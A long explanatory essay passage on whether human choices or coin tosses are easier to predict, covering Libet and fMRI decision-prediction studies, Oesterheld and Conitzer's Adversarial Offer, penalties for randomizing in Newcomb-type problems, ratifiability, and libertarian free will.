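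The best-known evidence about how spontaneous acts begin comes from an experiment by the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet, which the review *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility* describes. Participants watched a clock, flexed a wrist whenever they decided to, and noted when they first felt the urge. They reported feeling the urge about 200 milliseconds before the movement, but scalp electrodes picked up a slow electrical change, called the readiness potential, about 550 milliseconds before it. Many people concluded that the brain had decided before the person knew.

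The neuroscientist Aaron Schurger and two colleagues offered a different explanation in 2012. In their model, someone who may move whenever she likes has a weak, steady push towards moving, which random fluctuations in her brain activity add to or subtract from. She moves when the total crosses a threshold. This usually happens when the fluctuations are high, so when researchers align recordings to the moment of movement and average them, they see a gradual rise beforehand. The rise doesn't mean she had already decided when it began.

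On this account, an observer who sees activity rising can't be sure that a movement will follow, because many rises die away. Libet stressed something similar. *Free will beyond confusion*, a 2026 article, points out that he took the readiness potential to mark only the initiation of a movement, which the person might not carry out.

Schurger's model also concerns when a person moves, while a predictor in Newcomb's problem needs to know which option she takes. *Free Will, Determinism, and Epiphenomenalism*, a philosophical paper, makes the same distinction. It argues that the readiness potential could help to cause a "torn decision" (one between equally good options) without causing either option to win. Jeay Bizot (2023) reported an experiment that fits this. When participants waited until the last possible moment to decide, preparatory activity began a second or more before they pressed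 a button, but a computer program trained on the recordings couldn't predict their choice better than chance until very close to the movement.

### Reading a choice seven seconds ahead

Researchers using brain scanners claimed a much longer lead. *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008) reported an experiment with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in the blood supply. Participants watched a stream of letters that changed every half-second. When they felt the urge, they pressed a button with the left or right index finger, then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. They waited about 22 seconds before each press, and reported making nearly nine in ten of their decisions within a second of the movement.

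The researchers trained a program to recognize the patterns of activity that went with each choice. In the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, the patterns carried information about the coming choice 7 seconds before the participant reported deciding. Since the blood supply responds slowly to brain activity, the activity itself may have come up to 10 seconds before the report.

The accuracy that the paper describes as high was about 60 per cent (Lages and Jaworska 2012, *How Predictable are "Spontaneous Decisions" and "Hidden Intentions"?*). Lages and Jaworska also report that Soon and colleagues excluded 24 of 36 people because their choices between the two buttons were too uneven.

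Later experiments got similar results. Bode, He and colleagues (2011), in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, used a stronger scanner on 12 people and analysed data from 11. They could predict choices better than chance from about 7.5 seconds ahead, and their accuracy peaked at 57 per cent just before the decision. They suggest that brain activity drifts towards a threshold, much as in Schurger's model, except that the drift would carry information about which button the person will press. In a 2013 experiment, Soon's group asked people to choose between adding and subtracting two numbers. According to Lages, Boyle and Jaworska (2013), in *Flipping a coin in your head without monitoring outcomes?*, the group predicted these choices with 60 per cent accuracy up to 4 seconds ahead, using 17 people selected from 34.

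It would be hard to use these methods on Ben. The researchers aligned the scans to the moment of decision, which they learned only afterwards, but a predictor wouldn't know when the decision was coming. They also trained each program on many earlier choices by the same person. Hollmann, Rieger and colleagues (2011), in *Predicting Decisions in Human Social Interactions Using Real-Time fMRI and Pattern Classification*, worked on the first problem by analysing scans during a negotiation, but that doesn't help with someone who chooses once and has never been scanned.

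### Would a notebook do as well as a scanner?

Lages and Jaworska repeated the 2008 button task with 20 students and no scanner. They trained a similar program to predict each press from only the previous one. For 12 students who met Soon's criterion for balanced choices, the program was right 61.6 per cent of the time. For 19 of the 20 students, it was right 55.4 per cent of the time, which could easily be chance. When 11 people chose between addition and subtraction, it was right 64.1 per cent of the time.

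They suspected that the scanner had picked up traces of the previous choice. People's successive choices aren't independent, so a program that detected the last press could predict the next one without finding any sign of a decision forming.

In *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices*, Soon, Allefeld and colleagues (2014) replied that if the scans contained leftovers from the previous choice, a program should identify that choice from them better than the next one. They reran the analysis with every label moved back by one trial and found no usable information about the previous choice. This is good evidence against simple leftovers, though the comparison isn't entirely even, because it used the brain regions that had stood out for predicting the next choice.

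The dispute hardly matters to someone who only wants to predict Ben. In the same reply, the group reports that in its own experiments a program could predict a choice from the previous one 62 to 64 per cent of the time. So even if the brain signals really do indicate a coming choice, the scanner predicted it no better than the previous choice did.

The reply also describes the choices as close to random, at about 0.95 bits per trial, where a fair coin would give 1. This is less random than it sounds, because a source with two possible results gives 0.95 bits if an observer can predict it 63 per cent of the time. A coin gives more than 0.999 bits even if the observer knows which side it starts on.

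### How people try to be random

When people try to produce a random sequence of two options, they switch too often. Lages and colleagues cite a switching rate of about 60 per cent, whereas a fair coin switches half the time. If Ben switched 60 per cent of the time in matching pennies, Anna could win 60 per cent of the rounds by showing the opposite of whatever he showed last. She would gain an average of 20 cents a round.

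A program can look for patterns like this without knowing in advance what they are. Lages and colleagues give an example with ten choices between adding (A) and subtracting (S):

S, A, A, A, S, A, S, A, S, S

The next choice is S three times out of five after an A, and A three times out of four after an S. A program that always predicted a switch would get six of the nine later choices right, and with a guess at the first choice it would score 65 per cent on average. The example illustrates the method but is weak evidence of a pattern, because someone who chose the best rule after seeing ten tosses of a fair coin would score about the same. Lages and Jaworska avoided this problem by testing their program on choices it hadn't trained on. The 2013 paper comes with a demonstration program that lets readers test how predictable their own choices are.

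Professional athletes have a strong incentive to avoid such patterns and seem to do better. In 2001 the economists Mark Walker and John Wooders studied serves in top-level tennis matches. Servers won about equally often whichever side they served to, as the theory of mixed strategies predicts, but they still switched sides too often. In 2003 Ignacio Palacios-Huerta examined more than a thousand soccer penalties. Kickers succeeded about equally often on each side, and their choices did not detectably depend on earlier ones. Penalties are usually days or weeks apart, which may make it easier not to react to the last one.

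The notebook depends on a run of similar choices, so it would suit Leslie's player, who faced the two boxes twenty thousand times, better than Ben, who faces them once. Lu's critics could point out that Ben may have habits from other choices, but these experiments don't test whether a habit of switching between buttons carries over to a choice between boxes.

### Predicting ordinary choices

Most choices aren't ties, and a predictor can use the chooser's reasons. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 trained to predict what people do in psychology experiments. The data covered 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. In a typical task, a person chooses repeatedly between two slot machines and sees what each choice pays. The researchers trained Centaur on the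 choices of 90 per cent of the people in each experiment and tested it on the others.

For each choice, Centaur assigns a probability to every option. Its score is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the options people actually chose, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, against 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 0.64 (e⁻⁰·⁴⁴), 0.56 and 0.57 for the chosen option. With two options, giving each a probability of 0.5, as for a fair coin toss, would score 0.69.

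This 0.64 is not a hit rate. A forecaster who always named the most likely option could be right more or less often than that, and some of the experiments had more than two options. The paper reports 64 per cent accuracy for one social prediction game, but the match is a coincidence.

Centaur also kept some of its advantage on tasks it hadn't trained on. It scored 0.51 on a familiar task with a new cover story, and 0.42 on a task with three slot machines after training on tasks with other numbers of machines. On logical reasoning questions, which the researchers had left out of the training data, it scored 1.65 against Llama's 1.92.

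Centaur needs no access to the person's brain, but in these tests it did see their earlier choices in the same experiment. The data contained little about age or personality, which Binz and colleagues hope to add, and the base model dates from 2024, so 0.64 is not an upper limit on what a program could achieve. We can infer little about Ben from this result, though, because Centaur can exploit one slot machine having paid better than another. When someone's reasons are balanced, Centaur loses much of the information it could use.

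### Which is harder, and for whom?

The answer depends on what the observer has access to and how early the forecast must be ready:

| What the observer predicts | What the observer knows | How far ahead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hand-tossed coin | The starting side | Before the toss | Right 50.8% of the time |
| A hand-tossed coin | The exact launch | About half a second | Nearly always right, in principle |
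| A machine-tossed coin | An earlier toss with an identical launch | Before the toss | Right every time |
| A pseudorandom generator | The program and stored value | Any distance | Right every time |
| A fair quantum device | Everything physically accessible | Any distance | Right 50% of the time |
| A spontaneous button press | The previous press | One choice ahead | Right about 55–64% of the time |
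| A spontaneous button press | A brain scan and training on that person | Up to about 7 seconds | Right about 55–60% of the time |

For an observer who has to predict the outcome a few seconds ahead, a hand-tossed coin is usually harder to predict than a person's spontaneous choice. The gap is modest, though, and depends on the tosser. In the experiment by Bartoš and colleagues, someone who knew the record of the tosser whose coins wobbled most could predict that person's tosses about as accurately as researchers predicted button presses from brain scans. For an observer who can control or measure the launch, the coin is much easier to predict than the brain, because nobody can put a brain in exactly the same starting state twice.

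None of these experiments tested the same observer on both coins and brains, or tried to predict a coin toss from the tosser's brain. Predicting the toss this way might be harder than predicting a button press, because the observer would need to know exactly how the tosser's thumb was about to move, rather than only whether she would press left or right.

The experiments also don't support a Death who is always right about waverers. They fit better with the earlier example in which he is right 60 per cent of the time. In that example, if an agent values her life at $1,000, the coin's same-side bias would lower the most she should pay for it under EDT from $100 to $92. Even 60 per cent is probably too high, because Death wrote in his book the day before, and the earliest signal in any of these scans came about ten seconds before the choice.

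## May a predictor penalize people for randomizing?

A predictor who can't foresee the result of a coin toss can still penalize people for tossing one, as Nozick's does by withholding the million. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller with a financial motive to do the same. In the paper's Adversarial Offer, she has two boxes for sale at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy. Both believe her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time. For now, the buyer has no randomizer that she can't predict.

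Whichever box he buys, it contains $3 only if she was wrong about him, so on average buying is worth

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

Under EDT he should keep his dollar, but under CDT he should buy. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that she expected him to buy the first box and the second box. The first box is full with probability 1 − p₁ and the second with probability 1 − p₂. Since p₁ and p₂ can't add up to more than 1, at least one of the boxes is full with a probability of one half or more. By CDT, that box is worth at least

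0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

The buyer can work out beforehand that, once he has paid, he will agree with the seller that his box is probably empty. Oesterheld and Conitzer use this to make his loss certain. Suppose the seller made her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer cannot commit himself on Monday to buying nothing on Tuesday. He knows he will buy a box and should expect to lose 25 cents on it, so under CDT he should pay the 20 cents, even though he would lose nothing by refusing both offers.

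The seller can still profit if she is right only 51 per cent of the time, rather than 75, by using $2.02 instead of $3. She then makes about a cent per sale on average, and a buyer who follows CDT also expects to make at least a cent.

Someone suggested a more ordinary example in an online discussion of the paper. A friend offers Anna a game of rock-paper-scissors in which she gets $6 if she wins and pays $5 if she loses. She knows from experience that she wins 30 per cent of their games and loses 40 per cent, so playing costs her 20 cents on average. But whatever she believes about the friend's next move, she must expect at least one of her three moves to earn 33 cents or more on average, so under CDT she should play. People are predictable in this game. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online program that had reportedly won 61 per cent more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds.

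### Buying with a coin

A reader who teaches game theory objected that he would toss a fair coin to choose a box. If the seller expects him to buy but can't foresee the toss, exactly one of the boxes is full and the coin picks it half the time. He expects to gain 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. The 75 per cent figure no longer applies to him, for the same reason that a predictor's record doesn't apply to Anna when she tosses a coin in Newcomb's problem.

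Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that CDT never requires the buyer to toss a coin. If he thinks both boxes are equally likely to be full, he values choosing by coin toss exactly as much as taking either box, so CDT permits always taking the first. The seller can predict that, and the buyer will lose money. If one box always contains an extra cent, the buyer may not be indifferent between them, in which case under CDT he should take the better one without tossing.

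They also change the offer to deal with buyers who do toss a coin. The seller now leaves both boxes empty for anyone she predicts will randomize. She may not know how the coin will land, but she can still predict that the buyer will use one. If she is right, he pays a dollar for an empty box.

This penalty stops buyers from profiting, but it doesn't guarantee the seller a profit. A buyer who suspects that she expects him to toss a coin will also suspect that both boxes are empty. Under CDT, he should then buy neither.

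Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore let the predictor watch the buyer as well. She fills the boxes based on which one she thinks he will end up buying, then empties them if she sees him toss a coin. Tossing the coin now causes the loss, so CDT recommends against it. He chooses a box without the coin, as in the original offer, and loses 25 cents on average.

The seller might even detect the brain activity of someone reciting "Eeny, meeny, miny, moe" to himself. She needs such an ability if her buyers can randomize in their heads. A seller who could detect only coin flips would take a dollar from Anna, but if Ben randomized evenly between the boxes in his head and she couldn't predict the result, he would make 50 cents on average.

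### Punishing a method

Some readers thought this kind of penalty was unfair. One critic, who had earlier argued for the sampling predictor in *How to formalize predictors*, held that a predictor may respond to what an agent does and may sample from her probabilities any finite number of times. But the critic held that the predictor may not respond to the fact that she randomizes, any more than to her feeling wistful as she chooses. The critic compared the penalty to punishing people for following a particular decision theory. Any theory does badly in a problem designed to punish its followers, so a bad result there is no evidence against the theory.

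Oesterheld and Conitzer accept the point about punishing a theory by name, but add that such a problem gives no general way to make someone lose money voluntarily when he could walk away and lose nothing. A buyer can always refuse the Adversarial Offer. When the seller is watching, a buyer who follows CDT doesn't toss a coin, so he never incurs the penalty for randomizing, and his loss comes from a box he chose to buy.

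Daniel Kokotajlo, now known for his AI forecasts, asked why a predictor shouldn't respond to randomizing, given that people sometimes predict it and react to it. Someone may treat you differently if they see you settle a matter by tossing a coin. Another participant suggested that regulators couldn't choose between untested vaccines at random without alarming the public, even if they had no better way to choose. Kokotajlo thought that a theory is worse if following it loses money in such cases, and that AI systems might face such cases with very high stakes.

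The critic granted that such things happen, but replied that people can also predict which decision theory you follow and punish you for that. He drew the line between fair and unfair problems partly by which ones lead to interesting mathematics. Kokotajlo wanted a theory that does well in situations people might face, while the critic wanted a class of problems about which one can prove general results, so they were not disagreeing about what predictors can do.

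Another participant compared the penalty to a mathematics exam in which students lose marks for crossings-out. Students would do their rough work on other paper and copy out a clean version, so the visible working would become part of the answer and their real method would be on the rough paper. Likewise, if tossing a coin has its own payoff, it becomes one more option, and the agent must use some other method to decide whether to take it. The participant concluded that problems of this kind can't show which methods are good.

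The comparison is a good one, but punishing people for tossing a coin differs from punishing them for following a theory. If the predictor penalizes tossing a coin, every theory can take the penalty into account and advise against tossing, whereas people punished for following CDT suffer whatever CDT advises them to do.

Oesterheld replied that an agent's probabilities are part of her behaviour, but the arithmetic she does to reach them isn't. If she can randomize, she chooses a set of probabilities, and a predictor who responds to them is responding to her choice. He agreed that some uses of a coin should make no difference. If she tosses one to decide which option to evaluate first, and the order doesn't affect what she does, a predictor shouldn't reward or punish her for the toss.

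Oesterheld's argument seems the best answer to the charge of unfairness, but it justifies only a predictor who treats people with the same probabilities alike. If Anna and Ben each have a 50% chance of taking one box, he must punish both or neither. A predictor who punishes only those who "consciously randomize" is responding to something besides their probabilities, so the argument doesn't justify him. He would have to rely on Kokotajlo's point that people do react to such things.

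### Ratifiable choices

The critic's preference for a finite number of draws has a mathematical reason. A choice is ratifiable if it still looks best to the agent once she is sure of making it. A mixed strategy is ratifiable if every act it might lead to looks best once she is sure she will act with the strategy's probabilities. In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable, because someone who is sure she will one-box would still expect an extra $1,000 from taking the other box too.

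To see how this works in the Adversarial Offer, suppose that the seller is a sampling predictor. She draws one act with the buyer's own probabilities, fills whichever boxes he doesn't buy in that draw, and makes no other mistakes. Let *x* be his probability of buying the first box and *y* his probability of buying the second. In dollars, his options are worth:

First box: 3(1 − x) − 1 = 2 − 3x

Second box: 3(1 − y) − 1 = 2 − 3y

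Nothing: 0

None of his definite choices is ratifiable. If he is sure he will buy the first box, it is worth −$1 and the second is worth $2, so he wishes he had picked the second. If he is sure he will buy nothing, both boxes are full and he wishes he had bought one.

His only ratifiable strategy is to buy each box half the time. Both boxes are then worth 50 cents, so he has no reason to change. If he is more likely to buy one box, the other looks better. Buying nothing could look best only if *x* and *y*, his probabilities of buying each box, were both at least two-thirds, which is impossible.

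A ratifiable strategy needn't be the most profitable one. Against this seller, the buyer would do better to give each of his three options a probability of one third. He would then buy a box two-thirds of the time and gain $1 on average from each purchase, so his overall average gain would be 67 cents instead of 50. But if he were sure he would follow that strategy, he would want to buy a box every time.

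*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) proves that, in problems with finitely many situations and acts, a ratifiable strategy always exists if the payoffs are continuous, meaning that they never jump when the agent's probabilities change slightly. The proof uses a theorem by the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani. Whatever mixed strategy an agent is sure she is following, at least one strategy looks best to her. If two strategies look best, so does any mixture of them. And because payoffs are continuous, a strategy that looks best to agents following mixed strategies arbitrarily close to hers also looks best to her. Kakutani's theorem implies that, under these conditions, at least one strategy is among those that look best to an agent who is sure she is following it, which makes it ratifiable.

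Payoffs that depend on finitely many draws are always continuous. The probability of drawing one-boxing three times in a row, for example, is *p*³, which changes only slightly when *p* does. The expected payoff is a weighted sum of such terms. Bell and colleagues expect many real cases to be continuous, because even someone with an agent's source code may be unable to work out its exact probabilities but can always estimate them by running it several times. In a comment on *How to formalize predictors*, the post's author gives the existence of such solutions as a reason to prefer the sampling predictor to the distribution predictor.

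### How the penalty breaks the guarantee

Suppose now that the seller leaves both boxes empty whenever the buyer's probabilities are anything other than 0 or 1. She makes no mistakes about this or about his definite choices. His options are worth:

| What the buyer is sure he will do | First box | Second box | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the first box | −$1 | $2 | $0 |
| Buy the second box | $2 | −$1 | $0 |
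| Buy nothing | $2 | $2 | $0 |
| Randomize in any way | −$1 | −$1 | $0 |

As Oesterheld and Conitzer point out, he has no ratifiable option. If he is going to randomize, both boxes are empty and he would rather buy nothing. If he is sure he will buy nothing, both boxes are full and he would rather buy one. If he settles on one box, he would rather buy the other.

With the penalty, the value of the second box jumps when the buyer goes from almost certain to certain that he will take the first. Suppose he takes the first box 999 times in 1,000 and the second box otherwise. The second box is then worth −$1 to him, but it would be worth $2 if he were certain to take the first. With the sampling seller and no penalty, the same change would raise its value only from $1.997 to $2.

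A seller who relies on draws can still penalize randomizing, but only gradually. Suppose she draws twice from the buyer's probabilities and leaves both boxes empty if the draws differ. If *n* is his probability of buying nothing, the first box is full when both draws are "second box" or both are "nothing", so buying it is worth

3(y² + n²) − 1

The second box's value is given by the same formula, with *x* in place of *y*. All three options are worth 0 when he buys each box with a probability of just under 24 per cent and otherwise buys nothing. That strategy is ratifiable, and he breaks even on average. The penalty costs him the 50 cents he could have made, but he still has a stable choice because someone who randomizes only slightly will usually avoid the penalty.

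So the critic's rule still allows some penalties for randomizing. It rules out a penalty that applies in full to the slightest amount of randomizing, which only the seller in the table, who knows his exact probabilities, can impose.

Oesterheld mentioned an exception to the guarantee, which assumes that the agent weighs outcomes by their probabilities in the usual way. If she regards some punishment as so bad that no amount of money could make up for even a tiny chance of it, a predictor could rule out all randomizing by drawing just twice and imposing that punishment whenever the draws differ.

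If no option is ratifiable, the view that a rational choice has to be ratifiable rules out everything the buyer could do. Philosophers who hold this view might answer that he should be able to hide that he is randomizing. Oesterheld and Conitzer think that anyone who says this might as well say that Newcomb-type problems are impossible or irrelevant.

Other theories have less trouble with the penalty. Under EDT, the buyer in the table does best by buying nothing, which is worth 0. Under CDT, his current beliefs determine what he should do, although he may regret it. But EDT can also have trouble when payoffs jump. If a predictor fills the box "unless two-boxing is certain," an EDT agent has no best probability of two-boxing. Oesterheld overlooked this when he thought that jumps only break views based on ratifiability, which he didn't find very plausible. Jumps don't always cause trouble,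 though. Nozick's ban also makes the payoffs in Newcomb's problem jump, but two-boxing is still ratifiable and one-boxing is still the best choice under EDT.

Ratifiability also matters for some computer programs. Bell and colleagues study programs that learn by trial and error how much reward each act brings. They show that if such a program settles on a strategy and its reward estimates become accurate, that strategy must be ratifiable. In a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor samples from the program's probabilities, the program can therefore settle only on two-boxing, although one-boxing would bring more reward. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) gives this result as a motivation for having programs evaluate whole strategies directly. A program may also never settle, even though a ratifiable strategy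 exists. In Death in Damascus with free travel, the only ratifiable strategy is to go to each city half the time. One common type of program can't settle on it because it always favours whichever city currently looks better.

The continuity result is a good reason to prefer sampling predictors when building a general theory, but it gives us no reason to think it would be impossible or wrong for a seller to refuse to fill boxes for people who toss coins.

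### Should Newcomb's problem keep Nozick's ban?

The usual defence of the ban is that it keeps the original problem intact. In Newcomb's problem, you must choose whether to take one box or two when your choice is strong evidence of what is in the opaque box but can't affect it. Someone who tosses an unpredictable coin weakens that evidence and avoids the problem. People who pose the problem therefore often say that no chance device is available, or that something terrible happens to anyone who uses one. In one suggested version, the predictor takes back all the money in the boxes and empties the player's bank account. In a milder version, he treats randomizing as two-boxing.

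Neal considers the ban on randomizing unmotivated. He thinks everyone would find it odd if the predictor withheld the million from participants who used logarithms at any point in their reasoning, and he finds it similarly odd to rule out randomizing, which people often do in games.

Randomizing is less like using logarithms than Neal suggests, because an unpredictable coin makes a person harder to predict, which using logarithms doesn't in itself do. Neal shows that such a coin violates one of his conditions for a proper Newcomb problem, so an author who wants to keep that condition has a motive for the ban. His comparison works much better for a participant who lets her phone number decide. If the predictor knows her rule and can foresee her choice, withholding the million from her would be like withholding it from someone who used logarithms.

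Neal also thinks that the ban hardly matters, because participants in the standard problem typically have no reason to randomize. The usual arguments favour either one box or two, and anybody who finds them equally good can pick one option, perhaps swayed by an unconscious bias. At worst, he suggests, an author could say that the discussion doesn't apply to the rare participant who insists on randomizing. But if the predictor always predicts the more likely act, a participant can have a good reason to randomize, as the player with the two quantum flips did. She could never have gained more than $500 by it, so the ban closes a real but small loophole.

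*Dude, it's like you read my mind* offers a less drastic way to close the loophole. Its predictor fills the box with the same probability that the player one-boxes. Under that rule, somebody who takes both boxes once in 1,000 plays expects $999,001, compared with $1 under Nozick's ban. The rule preserves the conflict between EDT and CDT without a sudden jump in the expected payoff. It also doesn't depend on how the player decides, so it applies equally to somebody who wavers and somebody who flips a coin.

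An author can also stipulate, as Oesterheld and Conitzer do in their original offer, that the predictor can foresee the output of any randomizer the agent has. They argue that a decision theory should apply to such agents, for example a deterministic program whose source code the seller knows. People can be in this position too, if they have no time to toss a coin or face someone who can predict the random numbers on their phones. This stipulation removes the option of being unpredictable instead of penalizing people who take it. It also has to cover randomness in the agent's brain, so if Ben wavers between the boxes, the predictor can foresee what he will choose.

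## Which reasons for treating coins and brains differently hold up?

Someone who wants to treat Anna's coin differently from Ben's wavering can offer at least five reasons. The predictor may be able to foresee what Ben's brain will do but not how the coin will land. Ben's choice may be his own doing in a way that the result of the toss isn't Anna's. Tossing a coin is an extra act that other people can see and react to. A coin may make Anna choose differently from an exact copy of herself. And a coin may have objective chances while a brain has none.

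To test each reason, we can hold the feature it cites fixed and change where the randomness comes from.

Suppose Anna can settle her choice in any of four ways. She can toss a coin. She can use a pseudorandom generator on her phone, which plays its result through an earpiece. A surgeon can implant the same generator in her skull so that it tips her decision when her reasons are balanced. Or, without an implant, one of her own neurons can tip the decision by amplifying noise, either thermal noise from jostling molecules or the noise of a single quantum event. As far as Anna can tell, the odds are even in all four cases.

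| | Inside her body? | Can onlookers see it? | Objective chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin in the hand | No | Yes | Perhaps |
| Generator on the phone | No | No | No |
| Same generator in the skull | Yes | No | No |
| Noisy neuron | Yes | No | Perhaps |

The phone and implant cases differ only in where the generator is. If the boundary of the body matters in its own right, the treatment should change between these two cases.

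### What the predictor can foresee

A predictor can often foresee a person's choice better than a coin flip. He has examined the person, so he knows about her reasons, habits and moods. He hasn't examined the coin, and how it lands depends on a movement she hasn't made yet. A commenter on *How to formalize predictors* calls using a coin the classic way to draw at rock-paper-scissors against a mind reader.

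But the phone is also outside her head, and a predictor who has its program and stored value can foresee every result. So by this reasoning, he should treat even two external randomizers differently.

Moving the generator into her skull may even make it easier to predict. If he scans only her head, he will now find the program and the stored value, which he missed when they were on the phone in her pocket. The generator's location matters here only because he chose to scan just her head. If he had also scanned her phone, the operation would have made no difference.

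For the neuron, the answer depends on timing, as it did with Death. In a forum discussion of Newcomb's problem, one participant imagined a committed two-boxer who very occasionally takes one box. A good enough predictor can foresee this lapse if its causes are already present in the two-boxer's brain during the scan, but not if a few stray neurons fire afterward and start the cascade that produces it. Another participant added that rare events can be predictable. A fire alarm rarely rings, but anyone who knows there is a fire can predict that it will.

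The same discussion also shows that coins and brains can differ in how random they are. Suppose the two-boxer lapses once in a hundred times, and the predictor's best simulation is wrong one time in ten. The predictor would do better to skip the simulation and always predict two boxes, just as a forecaster in a desert does better to say "no rain" than to run a model with a 10 per cent error rate. A little noise in a brain may therefore have no effect on the forecast, while a fair coin always leaves an uninformed predictor guessing. Ben's odds are even, though, so this difference doesn't separate him from Anna.

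Foresight therefore justifies treating some coins and some brains differently, but the difference can run in either direction.

### Tossing as an extra act

Besides taking one box or two, Anna gets out a coin, tosses it, looks at it and does what it indicates. This takes time, and people may think less of her for it. Ben's wavering seems to add nothing to what he was going to do anyway.

The earpiece removes most of this difference. Nobody can see Anna consult her phone, while Ben may be swaying from one box to the other and muttering a counting rhyme. An onlooker who dislikes arbitrary choices has more to object to in Ben's behavior than in Anna's. Internal randomizing can have drawbacks too. The gadget that made Lu's penalty kicker randomize in her own brain left a scar.

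Oesterheld points out that a predictor may respond to what Anna chooses, so a defender could argue that she chose to randomize, whether or not anyone saw the toss. But Ben makes the same choice if he wavers on purpose, and Anna doesn't make it if she doesn't know she has the implant.

Any theory of choice can include these drawbacks in the value of tossing. Once it does, Anna's use of a coin gives no further reason to value her odds differently from Ben's.

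### Two copies who must choose differently

Some agents benefit from having a copy that reasons exactly as they do. If Anna plays a game with her copy, she can infer the copy's choice from her own, and under FDT she should choose as if deciding for both. Using a coin to choose seems to break this link. In the debate about penalties for randomizing, one participant gave the loss of such a link as a reason an agent might be unable to randomize freely.

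The clearest test is a game in which the link is a disadvantage. Anna and an exact copy of her are in separate, identical rooms, each with a left door and a right door. They win a prize only if they choose different doors.

If Anna and her copy have deterministic minds, they never win, because any reason Anna finds for going left will also occur to the copy. Two ordinary people could agree beforehand that the older one goes left, but Anna and her copy can't tell which of them is which.

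Now give each of them private noise, so that each goes left with probability *p*, independently of the other. They win if Anna goes left and the copy goes right, or the other way round:

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

Their chance of winning is highest at p = ½, where they win half the time. But if one random event settles both choices, they always go through the same door and never win.

A single formula covers all these cases. Let *ρ* be the correlation between their choices, which is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they are independent. Their chance of winning is

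2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)

With even odds and a correlation of 0.2, for example, they win 40 per cent of the time. The formula includes the odds and the correlation, but not the location of the randomizer.

| Source of randomness, with even odds | Do the copies agree? | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| One coin toss, announced in both rooms | Always | 0 |
| Neurons that respond to the same random flicker on a screen in each room | Always | 0 |
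| Phones with the same stored value | Always | 0 |
| Phones with separate random stored values | Half the time | ½ |
| A quantum coin in each room | Half the time | ½ |
| Quantum noise in each brain | Half the time | ½ |

Even an ordinary coin toss may not help the copies. If the copying extends to their hands, coins and the air in the rooms, and a toss is deterministic, both coins will land the same way. To get different results, the copies need either a truly random event or some difference between the rooms.

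If we reverse the game so that the copies win only by choosing the same door, private noise lowers their chance of winning. Deterministic copies always win, while copies with fair private randomizers win half the time, whether they use coins or neurons.

A commenter on *Dude, it's like you read my mind* was certain that an exact copy of Aaronson would make different choices from his, because randomness is at the root of nature. If that is right, the copies' brains can produce different choices without a coin. Aaronson's reply, that a predictor needs only the probabilities, works for the version of Newcomb's problem he has in mind. But the probabilities alone don't determine how often copies win this game. Two copies who each go left half the time would win about half their games if their choices were independent, and none if their choices always matched.

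The defender is right that most choices aren't ties. If someone asks Anna and her copy for the sum of 7 and 8, a little neural noise won't make them give different answers. For someone whose reasons clearly favor one option, deciding by a fair coin would break the match with her copy that her brain would have preserved. A fair coin therefore does differ from most brains most of the time, but the difference disappears in a near tie like Ben's.

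### Whose choice is it?

One possible reason is that Ben decides and Anna doesn't. This draws on an old argument about free will. Libertarians, in this debate, think that people have free will and that they couldn't have it if earlier events determined everything they did. Buchak (2013) explains in *Free Acts and Chance* that, for libertarians, indeterminism alone isn't enough to make an act free. If a coin toss settles what someone does, the act is no more up to her than if it had been determined all along. The indeterminism has to come from the act being ultimately up to the agent.

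On this view, Ben chooses between the boxes, and we can judge his choice by a theory of rational choice. Anna chooses only to toss the coin. She could still ignore the result, but as long as she is going to follow it, which box she takes isn't up to her.

In *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, Shabo tests this idea by moving a randomizer into someone's head. Scientists offer Clara a bet. If she accepts, she turns a key on a machine called the Randomizer, and a truly random event lights either a red lamp or a white one. She doubles her money if the red lamp lights and loses it if the white one does. Nobody thinks it is up to Clara which lamp lights.

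A month ago, during a root canal, the scientists put a smaller device in Clara's head without her knowledge. This Mini-randomizer works only half the time. When it works, it scrambles the signals involved in her deliberation and leaves her equally likely to accept or refuse the bet. When it fails, her own undetermined deliberation happens to leave her with the same even odds. She can therefore accept or refuse with the device working or failing, and each of these four outcomes has a probability of one quarter.

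Shabo then adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. Suppose the world went back to just before the device might switch on, and events ran forward again, well over a thousand times. All four outcomes would come up about equally often. Among the replays in which the device failed, nothing before Clara's decision would distinguish those in which she accepted from those in which she refused.

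The argument has two steps. When the device works, Clara's choice is no more up to her than which lamp lights. When the device fails, her choice is no more up to her than when it works. So an ordinary undetermined choice is no more up to her than which lamp lights.

A natural objection to the second step is that Clara acts on her own reasons without the device, whereas with it, her choice would make just as much sense to her but wouldn't be based on her reasons in the same way. Shabo allows that this may be a real difference, but replies that acting on one of two sets of reasons doesn't give Clara control over which set she acts on. He takes this to support van Inwagen's view that free will exists but is a mystery.

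The philosopher Robert Kane is the best-known opponent of that pessimism. In *Libertarianism*, Kane (2009) holds that free will requires people to be the ultimate originators of at least some of their purposes, and argues that this needn't reduce to chance or luck. His central examples are "self-forming actions", choices by which people shape their characters. According to Information Philosopher's *Robert Kane’s Libertarianism*, people making such choices have excellent reasons for each option and can therefore take responsibility for whichever they choose.

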